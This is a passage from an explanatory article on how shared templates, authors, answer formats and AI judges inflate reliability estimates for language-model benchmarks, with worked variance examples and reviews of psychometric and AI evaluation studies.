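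Even a tiny ICC can matter when the groups are large. MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject, so the median pair of models had a design effect of 1.88. For the models in fourth and fifth place, it was 31.5. They were 6.6 points apart, but much of the gap came from particular subjects. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% probability would take 432 questions without grouping but 13,621 with grouping by subject, more than the benchmark contains. Grouping also raised the number of pairs too close for MMLU-Pro to separate by this standard from four to six.

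The choice of models also partly explains the low median. In five of the nine pairs, the two models' answers correlated at 0.75 or higher, and the ICC never exceeded 0.001. When two models agree on almost every question, there is little room for differences between subjects, and closely related models are common on this leaderboard. In the other four pairs, the answers correlated at 0.45 to 0.58, and the ICC was between 0.003 and 0.036. This higher range is the better guide when comparing unrelated models.

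Subjects are much looser groups than templates. Two law questions may share only their subject, whereas two pencil problems from one template require the same steps in the same order. Items from one template should therefore have a higher ICC than questions from one subject, and the rough ICC of 0.1 from DiagnosticIQ is nearly three times the highest value on MMLU-Pro.

Kotawala tried other ways of grouping the questions. Random groups gave an ICC of about zero, as expected. When he grouped the questions into four levels of difficulty, the median ICC rose to 0.019 and the highest to 0.19. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because two models can't differ much on questions that nearly every model gets right or wrong. The same applies to templates: if one is trivial and another is moderately hard, the gap between two models will be larger on the second, even if neither model has a special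 weakness there.

### Does similar wording lead to shared errors?

If similar wording predicted correlated errors, a developer could find those errors by comparing the text of the items, without running any models. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark it examined and warns that near-duplicates make a benchmark look larger than it is. But these clusters show only that the prompts have similar text, not that models fail on them together.

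Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) had already compared models' failures across prompts in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. For each prompt in four benchmarks, they recorded how between 8 and 14 models performed, then measured how similar these records were between prompts. As a baseline, they randomly shuffled each model's results among the prompts. The similarity between the real records differed from the baseline on all four benchmarks, although not on every measure. The models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old.

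This showed that performance is correlated across prompts, but not why. Shuffling preserves each model's average but removes the difference between easy and hard prompts, so any benchmark with both should differ from the shuffled baseline, even if it has no model-specific effects.

When Ailem and colleagues gave the prompts different weights, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. The ranking couldn't change if harder prompts lowered every model's score by the same amount. So the models differed in which prompts they failed, though chance failures on single prompts could explain some of the movement. On one benchmark, the top two models changed places under about half of the random weightings, which suggests they were practically tied.

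Similar wording explained little of the correlation. Prompts with similar text had significantly similar results only on a news summarisation benchmark. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the text of the prompts did not predict which ones models failed together. ANLI also includes people's notes on why a model had answered wrongly, and the similarity of these notes did predict it. Several of the notes are about failures of arithmetic. Items from one template usually require the same reasoning as well as sharing their wording, which suggests that models will tend to fail them together.

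A later study of human test-takers found a stronger link between the text of items and the answers to them. Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, used the answers of 35,278 people to a 36-item questionnaire about close relationships. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate how similar each pair of items was in structure and meaning, apart from the trait the items were meant to measure. The ratings correlated at 0.50 with residual correlations, which measure how far answers to two items agree beyond what the trait predicts. Two standard measures of text similarity, one based on shared phrases and the other on shared vocabulary, correlated with them at only −0.10 and 0.06.

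Huang and colleagues call the 0.50 strong evidence that the ratings are valid, but it may reflect a trait missing from their model more than repeated wording. The questionnaire measures two traits, anxiety and avoidance, and they appear to have fitted a model with only one. Two items about anxiety could then have a high residual correlation because both measure anxiety, and a language model would also rate them as similar in meaning.

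### Looking for the model-by-template effect

Residual correlations are still the right kind of measure for this purpose. To calculate them, one predicts each model's chance of answering each item correctly from the model's ability and the item's difficulty, then subtracts the prediction from the actual result to get a residual. Psychometricians use the name Q3 for the correlation between two items' residuals across models. Shared difficulty can't raise Q3, because the prediction already includes difficulty. If some models are unusually good at pencil problems and others unusually bad, two pencil problems will have a positive Q3.

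*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports Q3 for five benchmarks, each with results from several thousand models. Its average over all item pairs ranged from 0.002 to 0.011. Fitting the predictions to the same data pushes this average towards zero, so the highest values are more informative. With the average subtracted, Q3 exceeded 0.20 for 0.2% of pairs in GSM8K and 2.1% in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with the other three benchmarks in between. The paper suggests shared templates or overlapping topics as the likely cause but doesn't check the pairs.

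These benchmarks were not generated from a few templates, so they serve as a baseline. By contrast, in a benchmark of a thousand items from ten templates, about 10% of all item pairs would share a template. No published study seems to have calculated Q3 for such pairs across a large set of language models.

The multilingual GSM-Symbolic study came close to answering this question. Enevoldsen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 46 model configurations, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. They included separate effects for templates, languages, models, and combinations of model and language, but not for combinations of model and template. In a variation, they let a template's difficulty differ between languages. The standard deviation of these differences was 0.92 logits, compared with 1.21 between templates in the main analysis. Translating a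 template can thus change its difficulty considerably, although the arithmetic stays the same. But the analysis estimates this change for all models together, so it doesn't show whether particular models have trouble with particular templates.

In another of their results, ten randomly chosen templates ranked the models almost exactly as all 100 did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This does not show that the effect is small, because the models' average accuracies ran from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of about 28 points, while the standard error of a score from ten templates was 7.3 points. Even if all of that error were specific to each model, scores from ten templates and from 100 would still correlate at about 0.97. Among models of similar ability, the same amount of model-specific error could easily change the order.

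Enevoldsen and colleagues have released the answers behind these results. Adding a model-by-template term to their analysis would directly estimate the effect for dozens of open models, though only for school arithmetic.

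## How much do shared templates inflate the estimate?

Shared templates can inflate a reliability estimate by almost nothing or by most of its value. The inflation is large when a benchmark has few templates, when models differ in which templates they do well on, and when their overall abilities are close together. In an invented benchmark of 1,000 items from 20 templates, the estimate is 0.987 if each template's items are split between the two halves, but 0.822 if they are all kept in the same half. Nobody seems to have published both figures for a real AI benchmark built from templates. Testers have made a similar comparison for reading tests, in which several questions share a passage.

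### Where the variance of a score comes from

Suppose a benchmark has T templates with m items each, and a model's score is the share of all Tm items that it gets right. Difficulty that all models share adds nothing to the variance across models, but three things do:

- Vp, the variance of the models' overall levels
- Vpt, the variance of the model-by-template effects
- Vpi, the variance of whatever remains in a single answer, including luck and a model's particular trouble with one item

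A model's score averages T template effects and Tm of these remainders. If they are all independent, averaging divides their variances by T and by Tm:

variance of scores = Vp + Vpt/T + Vpi/(Tm)

The Stanford AIMS Lab uses a similar sum to plan evaluations in which several raters mark each answer. One part of the error shrinks as the number of items grows, another as the number of raters grows, and a third with both. In the sum above, Vpt/T shrinks only as the number of templates grows.

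True variance is Vp + Vpt/T for conclusions about the same T templates with new values in their slots, but only Vp for conclusions about new templates. Lee and Harris describe the same choice with testing days in place of templates. An investigator might want to know how consistent results would be with different questions on a different day, but report coefficient alpha from a single sitting. Alpha leaves out differences between days, so it will probably overestimate the reliability the investigator wanted to know.

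### What each split counts as true variance

A within-template split puts m/2 items from every template in each half. Suppose a model scores 30 points higher on pencil problems than its overall level and the template's difficulty predict. With 20 templates, this raises its score on each half by 1.5 points. The halves therefore share the template effects as well as the overall level, and their covariance is Vp + Vpt/T. They don't share the remainders, and each half averages Tm/2 of them, so each half has a variance of Vp + Vpt/T + 2Vpi/(Tm).

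When two halves have the same variance V and a covariance of C, the Spearman–Brown formula becomes 2C ÷ (V + C). Here that gives

within-template estimate = (Vp + Vpt/T) ÷ (Vp + Vpt/T + Vpi/(Tm))

A between-template split puts T/2 whole templates in each half. The model's knack for pencil problems now adds 3 points to one half and nothing to the other. The covariance is only Vp, while the variance of each half rises to Vp + 2Vpt/T + 2Vpi/(Tm). The step-up gives

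between-template estimate = Vp ÷ (Vp + Vpt/T + Vpi/(Tm))

Both estimates divide by the variance of the full score. The only difference is whether Vpt/T counts as true variance.

Many researchers split items at random without looking at templates. If each of 20 templates has 50 items, a random split usually puts between 20 and 30 of a template's items in each half, which is close to a within-template split. Over all random splits into equal halves, the average covariance is Vp plus a share of Vpt. That share is the chance that an item from one half and an item from the other are siblings, which is (m − 1)/(Tm − 1). Coefficient alpha is the average Flanagan–Rulon estimate over the same splits, so

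alpha = (Vp + Vpt × (m − 1)/(Tm − 1)) ÷ (Vp + Vpt/T + Vpi/(Tm))

With 50 items per template, the share is almost 1/T and alpha nearly equals the within-template estimate. With two items per template, the share is about half of 1/T, so alpha falls midway between the two estimates. With one item per template, no two items come from the same template, so alpha equals the between-template estimate.

### A worked example

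In an invented example, a benchmark has 20 templates with 50 items each, and Vp is 0.01, Vpt is 0.04 and Vpi is 0.16. The corresponding standard deviations are 10 percentage points for the models' overall levels, 20 for the model-by-template effects and 40 for the remainders. Right-or-wrong items could produce these values if the average score were around 60%.

The variance of the scores is 0.01 + 0.04/20 + 0.16/1,000, or 0.01216. Of that, 0.002 comes from the model-by-template effects and only 0.00016 from the remainders.

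| Split | Covariance of the halves | Split-half correlation | Stepped-up estimate | Standard error of measurement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within templates | 0.01200 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 1.3 |
| Random (average, same as alpha) | 0.01196 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 1.4 |
| Between templates | 0.01000 | 0.698 | 0.822 | 4.6 |

The standard errors differ more than the reliabilities do. A 95% interval around a model's score extends 2.5 points either way using the within-template figure, but 9.1 points for conclusions about new templates. If two models score 5 points apart, the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points if the templates stay the same and 6.6 points if they change. The lead looks secure on the same templates, but it could easily be due to which 20 templates the developer wrote.

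The estimate from a single between-template split depends on which templates end up together, and there are 92,378 ways to divide 20 templates into two sets of ten. The average Flanagan–Rulon estimate over all these splits can be found without computing each one, because it equals coefficient alpha calculated from the 20 template averages instead of the 1,000 items. Here that alpha is 0.822.

### Why Flanagan–Rulon doesn't remove the inflation

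The Flanagan–Rulon formula gives the same estimates as Spearman–Brown in this example because the halves of each split have equal variances. If the within-template halves were tau-equivalent but had unequal error variances, switching to Flanagan–Rulon would lower the 0.987 estimate by at most 0.0002. Keeping all items from each template in the same half lowers the estimate by 0.16.

Like Spearman–Brown, Flanagan–Rulon treats everything the two halves share as true variance. This includes the 1.5 points that the model especially good at pencil problems gains on both halves of a within-template split.

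The choice of formula can matter more with a between-template split because its halves correlate less strongly. At a correlation of 0.698, using Flanagan–Rulon instead of Spearman–Brown could lower the estimate by up to 0.030 if the halves were tau-equivalent. Even that reduction is less than a fifth of the difference between the two splits.

### When the inflation is negligible

The within-template estimate exceeds the between-template one by Vpt/T divided by the variance of the scores. When this difference is small, it is roughly Vpt/(T × Vp), so keeping it below 0.01 requires Vpt to be less than about 1% of T × Vp. In the worked example, the standard deviation of the model-by-template effects would have to fall from 20 points to about 4.5.

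Data from real benchmarks show roughly how large these effects are. The ICC of paired differences measures how strongly the gap between two models varies from one group of items to another, and it equals Vpt ÷ (Vpt + Vpi). Subtracting one model's answers from another's doubles both variances, so their ratio stays the same. The next table applies three earlier ICCs to the invented benchmark, keeping Vpt + Vpi at 0.20.

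| ICC of paired differences | Source of the ICC | Standard deviation of model-by-template effects (points) | Within-template estimate | Between-template estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | MMLU-Pro subjects, median pair of models | 1.4 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| 0.036 | MMLU-Pro subjects, highest pair | 8.5 | 0.982 | 0.948 |
| 0.10 | DiagnosticIQ rules, rough estimate from one pair | 14.1 | 0.984 | 0.894 |
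| 0.20 | Worked example | 20.0 | 0.987 | 0.822 |

As template effects grow, the within-template estimate rises slightly while the reliability for new templates falls. A developer who looked only at the within-template estimate would think the benchmark was improving.

DiagnosticIQ has 118 rules, not 20, so its scores depend much less on which rules were chosen. The standard errors from the two t-tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro imply a standard error of measurement per model of about 0.9 points if the test were repeated with new rules and 0.4 if it were repeated with the same rules. If those values held for other models, and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the between-template estimate would be 0.992 and the within-template estimate 0.999. For a group of leading models with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimates would be 0.54 and 0.92.

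The inflation is probably also negligible for the multilingual version of GSM-Symbolic, which has 100 templates and results from models of very different ability. Even if none of the differences between templates were due to shared difficulty, the reliability for new templates would be about 0.993, so the inflation is at most 0.007.

This advantage can disappear when the models have similar overall levels. In the worked example, reducing the standard deviation of those levels from 10 points to 2 gives a within-template estimate of 0.94 and a between-template estimate of 0.16. The example may exaggerate the problem for closely related models, because their Vpt is probably smaller too.

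### More siblings or more templates

A developer who wants a more reliable benchmark might use the Spearman–Brown formula to decide how many items to add. From a reliability of 0.822, the formula predicts 0.903 for a benchmark twice as long. In the worked example, doubling the number of templates does give 0.903, but doubling the number of siblings gives only 0.828, although both changes lengthen the benchmark to 2,000 items.

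| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Within-template estimate | Reliability for new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.938 | 0.781 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.987 | 0.822 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.993 | 0.828 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 0.993 | 0.903 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.947 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | cannot be calculated | 0.980 |

With 20 templates, the reliability for new templates cannot exceed Vp ÷ (Vp + Vpt/20), or 0.833, however many items the program generates from each template. Ten items per template already give a reliability of 0.781. Spreading the original 1,000 items over 100 templates would raise it to 0.947.

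According to Ellis and Sijtsma, the Spearman–Brown formula holds for conclusions about a whole pool of items if and only if the error variance falls in inverse proportion to test length. They note that studies of test design routinely assume that it does. Extra siblings don't meet this condition. In the example, doubling the templates halves the error variance, from 0.00216 to 0.00108, while doubling the siblings only reduces it to 0.00208, a fall of less than 4%.

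For conclusions about the same 20 templates, the formula correctly predicts that doubling the number of siblings raises reliability from 0.987 to 0.993. But the within-template estimate also rises to 0.993 if the developer doubles the number of templates instead, so we can't use it to tell which change makes conclusions about new templates more reliable.

New templates cost more than new siblings, because someone has to write and check them. The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends comparing such costs with the error that each source contributes. Minimising the error variance for a fixed budget gives a simple rule:

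best number of items per template = √((cost of a template ÷ cost of an item) × (Vpi ÷ Vpt))

If writing a template costs as much as producing and running 25 items, the best number of items per template in the worked example is √(25 × 4), or 10. The budget for 20 templates with 50 items each would then cover 42 templates with 10 items each. The benchmark would shrink from 1,000 items to 420, but its reliability for new templates would rise from 0.822 to 0.882.

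### Questions that share a reading passage

Reading tests have long had the same structure, with several questions about each passage, so knowing the topic or misunderstanding a key sentence can affect all of a student's answers about it. Testers call such a group of questions a testlet. In *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests*, Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991) recalculated the reliability of two reading comprehension tests made up of four testlets, taking the grouping into account, and found that the traditional coefficients had substantially overestimated it.

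When a test has few passages, even a modest passage effect can inflate alpha. In an invented test with four passages and ten questions on each, the variance in students' overall ability, Vp, is 0.03. Vpt is a third of that, 0.01, and measures how much better or worse a student does on one passage than on the others, like the model-by-template effect in a benchmark. If Vpi is 0.17, alpha calculated from the 40 questions is 0.88, but the reliability for new passages is 0.82.

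A study of the SAT, the US college admissions test, checked such estimates against a second form of the test. Lawrence (1995), in *Estimating Reliability for Tests Composed of Item Sets*, examined the verbal sections of the old SAT and a new version with larger groups of questions per passage. She compared three kinds of estimate:

- internal consistency, from a single sitting
- the covariances between parts of the test, also from a single sitting
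- the agreement between parallel forms taken at two sittings

After an adjustment for differences in the spread of scores, the second and third estimates tended to be similar, and both were lower than the first.

The part-based estimates were about as low as the parallel-form estimate, which is the strongest evidence that the inflation is real and that a suitable split can avoid it. A parallel form has new passages, so its agreement with the first form shows how well scores carry over to them. Day-to-day changes in the students between the two sittings might also have lowered that estimate. But the part-based estimates came from one sitting and were still similar, so those changes probably did little to lower the parallel-form estimate.

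The new SAT, introduced in 1994, relied much more on passage-based questions than the old one. In *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?*, Wainer and Thissen (1998) discussed what would follow if this change lowered the test's reliability. They also compared the SAT with two other admissions tests whose testlets differ in size, the LSAT for law schools and the TOEFL for speakers of other languages. The derivation above suggests that size matters because, if the total number of questions stays the same, larger testlets mean fewer passages, which increases Vpt/T.

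The effect depends on how questions are grouped. *Estimating Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement for Complex Reading Comprehension Tests* (Lee, 2000) compared seven statistical models of reading tests. Reliabilities differed from alpha by a non-negligible amount when the models included passages and their themes as sources of variation, but were close to alpha when they included content categories or types of passage. One likely reason is that a new form of a test has different passages but keeps the same mix of categories and types, so students' strengths in particular categories count as part of what the test measures. Templates are like passages if a future benchmark would use new ones, and like categories if it would keep the same ones.

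Tests that combine testlets with separate questions need a more detailed analysis, because only some of the questions share material. *Extended Multivariate Generalizability Theory With Complex Design Structures*, by Brennan, Kim and Lee, uses two real datasets to illustrate that error variances and reliability-like coefficients can be biased when the analysis doesn't match the structure of the test and the conclusions people want to draw. A benchmark that mixes refilled templates with individually written questions would have the same problem.

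The same bias appears in analyses that estimate ability from a statistical model of each answer. Li (2009) warns in *An Information Correction Method for Testlet-Based Test Analysis* that treating testlet questions as independent often underestimates the error in a person's estimated ability. Li corrects for this with a design effect calculated from variance components.

An item-level alpha alone can't show how much shared templates inflate the estimate. *Investigating Alternative Approaches for Analyzing Item/Task Model Data* (Olsen, Olsen and Smith, 2010) analyses a certification exam in database design. Each form had 50 questions based on six scenarios, and about 630 people took each form. Alpha was 0.939 for one form and 0.928 for the other.

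On the first form, the scenarios had between 5 and 12 questions each, so about 16% of all pairs of questions shared a scenario. If those pairs had the same average covariance as the other pairs, the reliability for new scenarios would also be 0.939. If their average covariance were twice that of the other pairs, it would be about 0.81.

A principal components analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to get right or wrong together, gives some reason to expect a difference. On each form, Olsen and colleagues found one dominant component that involved all 50 questions and smaller components that mainly involved questions from a single scenario. The smaller components suggest some scenario effect, but they don't translate directly into a value for Vpt.

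### Opposite splits in two AI studies

Two 2026 studies of AI evaluation used grouped items, and one split the items within groups while the other kept the groups whole. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested how well 17 open models graded students' short answers to science questions. The models sorted each answer into one of five categories, such as correct, contradictory or partially correct. Each question had answers from several students, so the answers to one question resemble sibling items.

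The researchers randomly split the student answers within each question and estimated every model's marking ability separately on each half. Over ten random splits, the average correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.996 on one dataset and 0.994 on the other. The Spearman–Brown formula would raise these to 0.998 and 0.997.

Cong and colleagues accounted for possible relationships between answers to the same question by including an effect for each combination of marker and question in their statistical model. This corresponds to the model-by-template effect. However, the correlations still aren't evidence about new questions. Both halves contain the same questions, so a model that happens to be well suited to them on average will have a higher estimated ability in both. The fitting procedure makes this more likely because it penalises question effects more heavily than differences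 in ability, and so tends to attribute a model's average advantage to its ability.

The correlations might have stayed high even if the split had kept each question entirely within one half. The models ranged from 0.8 billion to 14 billion parameters and differed widely in estimated ability, which makes high reliability easier to reach. The published figures don't show how much of the agreement would remain with that split.

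The second study, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), measured people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. For each of 258 conversations, it used four versions of the answer, with an advertisement placed before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the six pairs of versions from each conversation, both with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored.

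To measure how consistent the preferences were, the researchers randomly divided the conversations into two halves, keeping all comparisons from the same conversation in the same half. They estimated how much people preferred each of the four positions in each half, correlated the two sets of four values, and applied the Spearman–Brown formula. Over 100 random splits, the reliabilities ranged from 0.952 to 0.999 across six questions about the versions, such as which one read more naturally. For overall preference, reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it.

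This is equivalent to a between-template split. An unusually annoying advertisement in the middle of one answer would affect only the half containing that conversation, so the high reliabilities support conclusions about new conversations of the same kind.

These results offer less support for conclusions about other people. Only 12 students and researchers made the judgements. The split kept conversations whole, which removed the effects that conversations share, but it did not assign different people to different halves. If several of the judges particularly disliked advertisements at the start of an answer, this would have affected both halves and raised the correlation.

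Comparing the two studies can't show how much shared templates inflate the estimate. Cong and colleagues measured 17 models, while Ai and colleagues measured four positions for an advertisement, and a correlation based on only four values can be very high when one position is clearly unpopular. Measuring the inflation directly requires both kinds of split on the same set of answers. No published study appears to have done this for an AI benchmark built from templates, although anyone with a benchmark's item-by-item results could calculate both estimates without rerunning the models.

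## Does it matter if one author or one model wrote all the items?

It can matter, because items without a common template may still share an author's habits of wording, a response format or a scorer, and each of these can help some models more than others. An effect in every item is also in both halves of every split, so split-half estimates and coefficient alpha include it in true variance. Models usually score too high on benchmarks they write, mostly because they repeat the mistakes in their own answer keys. There is less evidence on how much changing the writer affects the ranking of other models.

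### An effect that no split can find

An author's habits, such as long sentences, double negatives or trick questions, are a problem when they suit some models better than others. The author then has the same effect as a single template that covers the whole benchmark.

Suppose 1,000 items share no templates but have one author. The models' overall levels have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the author's habits shift each model's score by an amount with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If single answers are as noisy as in the earlier example with 20 templates, a split-half estimate will be about 0.987, but the reliability for items by other authors will be 0.822. The example with 20 templates had the same two figures, but a between-template split gave the lower one. Items by a single author can't be split between authors, so the lower figure can't be estimated this way.

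A writing habit that appears in only some items is easier to detect. A researcher who suspects that double negatives trip up certain models can put all the items with double negatives in one half and see whether the split-half correlation falls.

### Wording and answer format

Small changes in wording can reorder models. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) gave eleven models instructions in several forms and ranked the models separately for each form. Compared with the reference form, between 7.4% and 24.1% of model pairs changed order. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth. Some closely matched pairs would have changed places by chance. An author who always uses the same form would not see these reversals.

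Multiple-choice questions add another shared influence, because some models prefer certain answer letters. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and picks A whenever it has to guess. If A is correct for a quarter of the questions, the model scores 70%, the same as it would by guessing at random on the questions it doesn't know. If A is correct for 40% of them, the model scores 76%. A random split puts about the same share of A answers in each half, so the extra six points look like ability.

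Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models on 500 MMLU questions and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. After overall skill, the strongest pattern grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer. When Ali moved the options to new letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. The pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time. Without that model, only a weaker pattern remained.

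Ali also found that the way a test is run can create shared errors across unrelated questions. He detected none when one model answered the same questions many times with independent random sampling, but they appeared when all the questions in a run had the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found a similar pattern in a much larger set of 1,348 models. They analysed 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and estimated how much each model gained or lost on items with a particular correct answer, such as "Yes" or "A". Two models differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but leaving out these estimated gains and losses moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions. Many models on such a long list have similar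 scores, so a small change in score can move a model many places.

Items with different correct answers may also differ in content, so some of this contribution may not come from the format. But in a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found that the grouping by correct answer was stronger when they scored the models' choice of letter than when they scored the text of the options.

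A high split-half reliability is therefore evidence only about the format the items share. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how conventional the one-word answers of 105 models were. Model rankings from random halves of its categories had a median correlation of 0.87, or 0.93 after the Spearman–Brown correction. Both halves asked for one-word answers, so neither figure shows whether the same models would be conventional in longer answers.

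### A questionnaire for 25 models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* allows a comparison between two item formats. Its author wrote 240 statements and 60 scenarios covering 12 dimensions of model behaviour, such as hedging and refusing requests. Models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5 and chose one of four responses to each scenario. After a factor analysis of the statements, 100 remained, grouped into five factors.

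| Factor | Statements | Alpha | Stepped-up odd–even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| Deference | 26 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Guardedness | 16 | 0.936 | 0.977 |
| Boldness | 10 | 0.930 | 0.927 |
| Verbosity | 19 | 0.940 | 0.953 |

For guardedness, alpha and the odd–even coefficient differ by 0.04 on the same answers. Alpha is the average Flanagan–Rulon estimate over all equal splits, while the odd–even figure comes from a single split. Unequal spread could explain the whole gap only if one half's standard deviation were about 50% larger than the other's. The gap could also arise if the odd–even split happened to put similar statements in opposite halves, which would be likely if the list kept statements about the same behaviour together.

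Neither coefficient can detect what all the statements have in common. The author deliberately worded them alike, preferring phrases such as "I tend to" and avoiding words such as "always". Models also describe themselves by rating every statement on the same agreement scale.

Using scenarios removed some of what the items had in common, and the agreement disappeared. Across the 12 dimensions, models' scores on the statements and the scenarios had an average correlation of −0.067. A model that described itself as cautious in the statements was no more likely than any other to appear cautious in the scenarios.

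This comparison doesn't show how far the high coefficients overstate reliability. The coefficients are for the five factors, but the format check used the 12 original dimensions. The factor analysis had regrouped the statements, and Responsiveness alone draws on 11 of the 12 dimensions. There were also only five scenarios per dimension, so the scenario scores may be unreliable. Low reliability probably doesn't fully explain the result, though, because a true correlation of 0.8 would still appear as about 0.42 if reliability were 0.3 for the scenarios and 0.9 for the statements. The same person wrote both sets of items, so the comparison tests the effect of format but not of authorship.

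The models also answered a standard personality questionnaire, which shows how a format can inflate alpha. Alpha was 0.932 for the statements that describe an extravert, but fell to 0.167 when the scale also included statements that describe the opposite. The paper attributes this to a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. This tendency must vary between models, since a uniform shift wouldn't change alpha. Reversed statements reveal this tendency because agreeing with them lowers the score. Few reversed statements for boldness and verbosity remained in the new questionnaire after item selection, so the same tendency may have raised those two alphas.

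### Scoring by an AI judge

Benchmarks with open-ended answers often use a language model as the judge. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of them for analysis. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), they tested two predictors of how similarly a pair of benchmarks ranks models: whether both claimed to measure the same concept, and whether they shared a scoring method, meaning that both used a language model as the judge or neither did. The coefficient was 0.526 for sharing a scoring method and −0.058 for claiming to measure the same concept.

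More than one model served as judge, so this result concerns judging as a method rather than the habits of one judge. It hardly changed when the researchers rescored four of the benchmarks with a different judge.

The evidence for a scoring effect is weaker than the coefficients suggest, because scoring method and concept overlap heavily. AI judges appear to have scored only refusal benchmarks, so the scoring predictor largely separates refusal from the other two concepts, reasoning and comprehension, which ranked models similarly anyway. When Desai and colleagues also distinguished multiple-choice questions from short answers marked by exact match, format and concept both mattered, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

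Two narrower comparisons avoid some of this overlap. A multiple-choice version of one refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the refusal benchmarks with AI judges. Among tests of social bias, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between race and gender scores from the same benchmark than between scores for the same category, such as gender, from two different benchmarks. Parts of one benchmark share their authors, task and scoring, and the comparison doesn't show which of these matters most.

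Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked anonymous answers to medical questions. Judges placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did. One of those two answers usually came from the judge itself, so the figure doesn't separate a preference for other models in its family from a preference for its own answers.

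This bias doesn't always change the ranking. *Re-Search* (2026), which tested models in a questioning game about research ideas, found that judges rated their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. Leaving out each model's related judge did not change the order of the models. When there is a reference answer, the choice of judge may matter less than the question format. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that rankings on GPQA and MMLU-Pro changed when models had to write their own answers, but changed only slightly when a different model marked those answers.

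### Do models score higher on items they wrote?

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks and then take all of them. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, and compared this ratio with the same ratio on a human-written benchmark. On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own mathematics test and 0.058 higher on its own language test. If the reference models averaged 60%, the mathematics difference would be about six percentage points.

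The researchers then changed one part of the benchmark at a time.

| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Its choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Its style of wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The parts add up to more than the total because their effects overlap. Answer keys matter most because a model that gets a problem wrong while writing the key will often make the same mistake when it takes the test, and its wrong answer then counts as correct. OpenAI's o3-mini, used in place of human checkers, judged 88% of the keys' answers correct. The human-written benchmarks were also an imperfect standard, since Yuan and colleagues found that some models had probably seen them in training.

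Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation, which needed no answer key. Three models wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated them into English. Either an independent metric or the model that wrote the text then ranked the translations from first to third. The table compares each model's average rank on its own benchmark with its rank on the other two. A negative number means the model did better on its own benchmark.

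| Model | Wrote the texts | Wrote the texts and judged the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

Most of Claude's advantage came from judging, while GPT-4.1 had most of its advantage even when it only wrote the texts. The advantage was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara.

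The researchers also tried open-ended chat prompts and described the bias in English and Korean as near zero, which is true for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba, although part of the English bias came from GPT-4.1 ranking all three models generously.

### How varied are model-written items?

Model-written items tend to be less varied than human ones, at least in languages the models handle poorly. In the translation study, all three models' texts had a narrower vocabulary than human-written texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Texts by the same model also resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when their topics differed.

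This sameness seems to cause part of the bias. When Xu and colleagues kept only the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts, Claude's advantage from writing disappeared, and GPT-4.1's was −0.20, compared with −0.30 for the 50 least varied.

The choice of writer also greatly affects how varied the wording is in English. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the number of different two-word sequences in the mathematics benchmarks ranged from about 14,000 when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the items to 57,000 when Gemini 2.0 Flash did. But varied wording doesn't guarantee that errors on different items are independent.

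### Do rankings change with a different writer?

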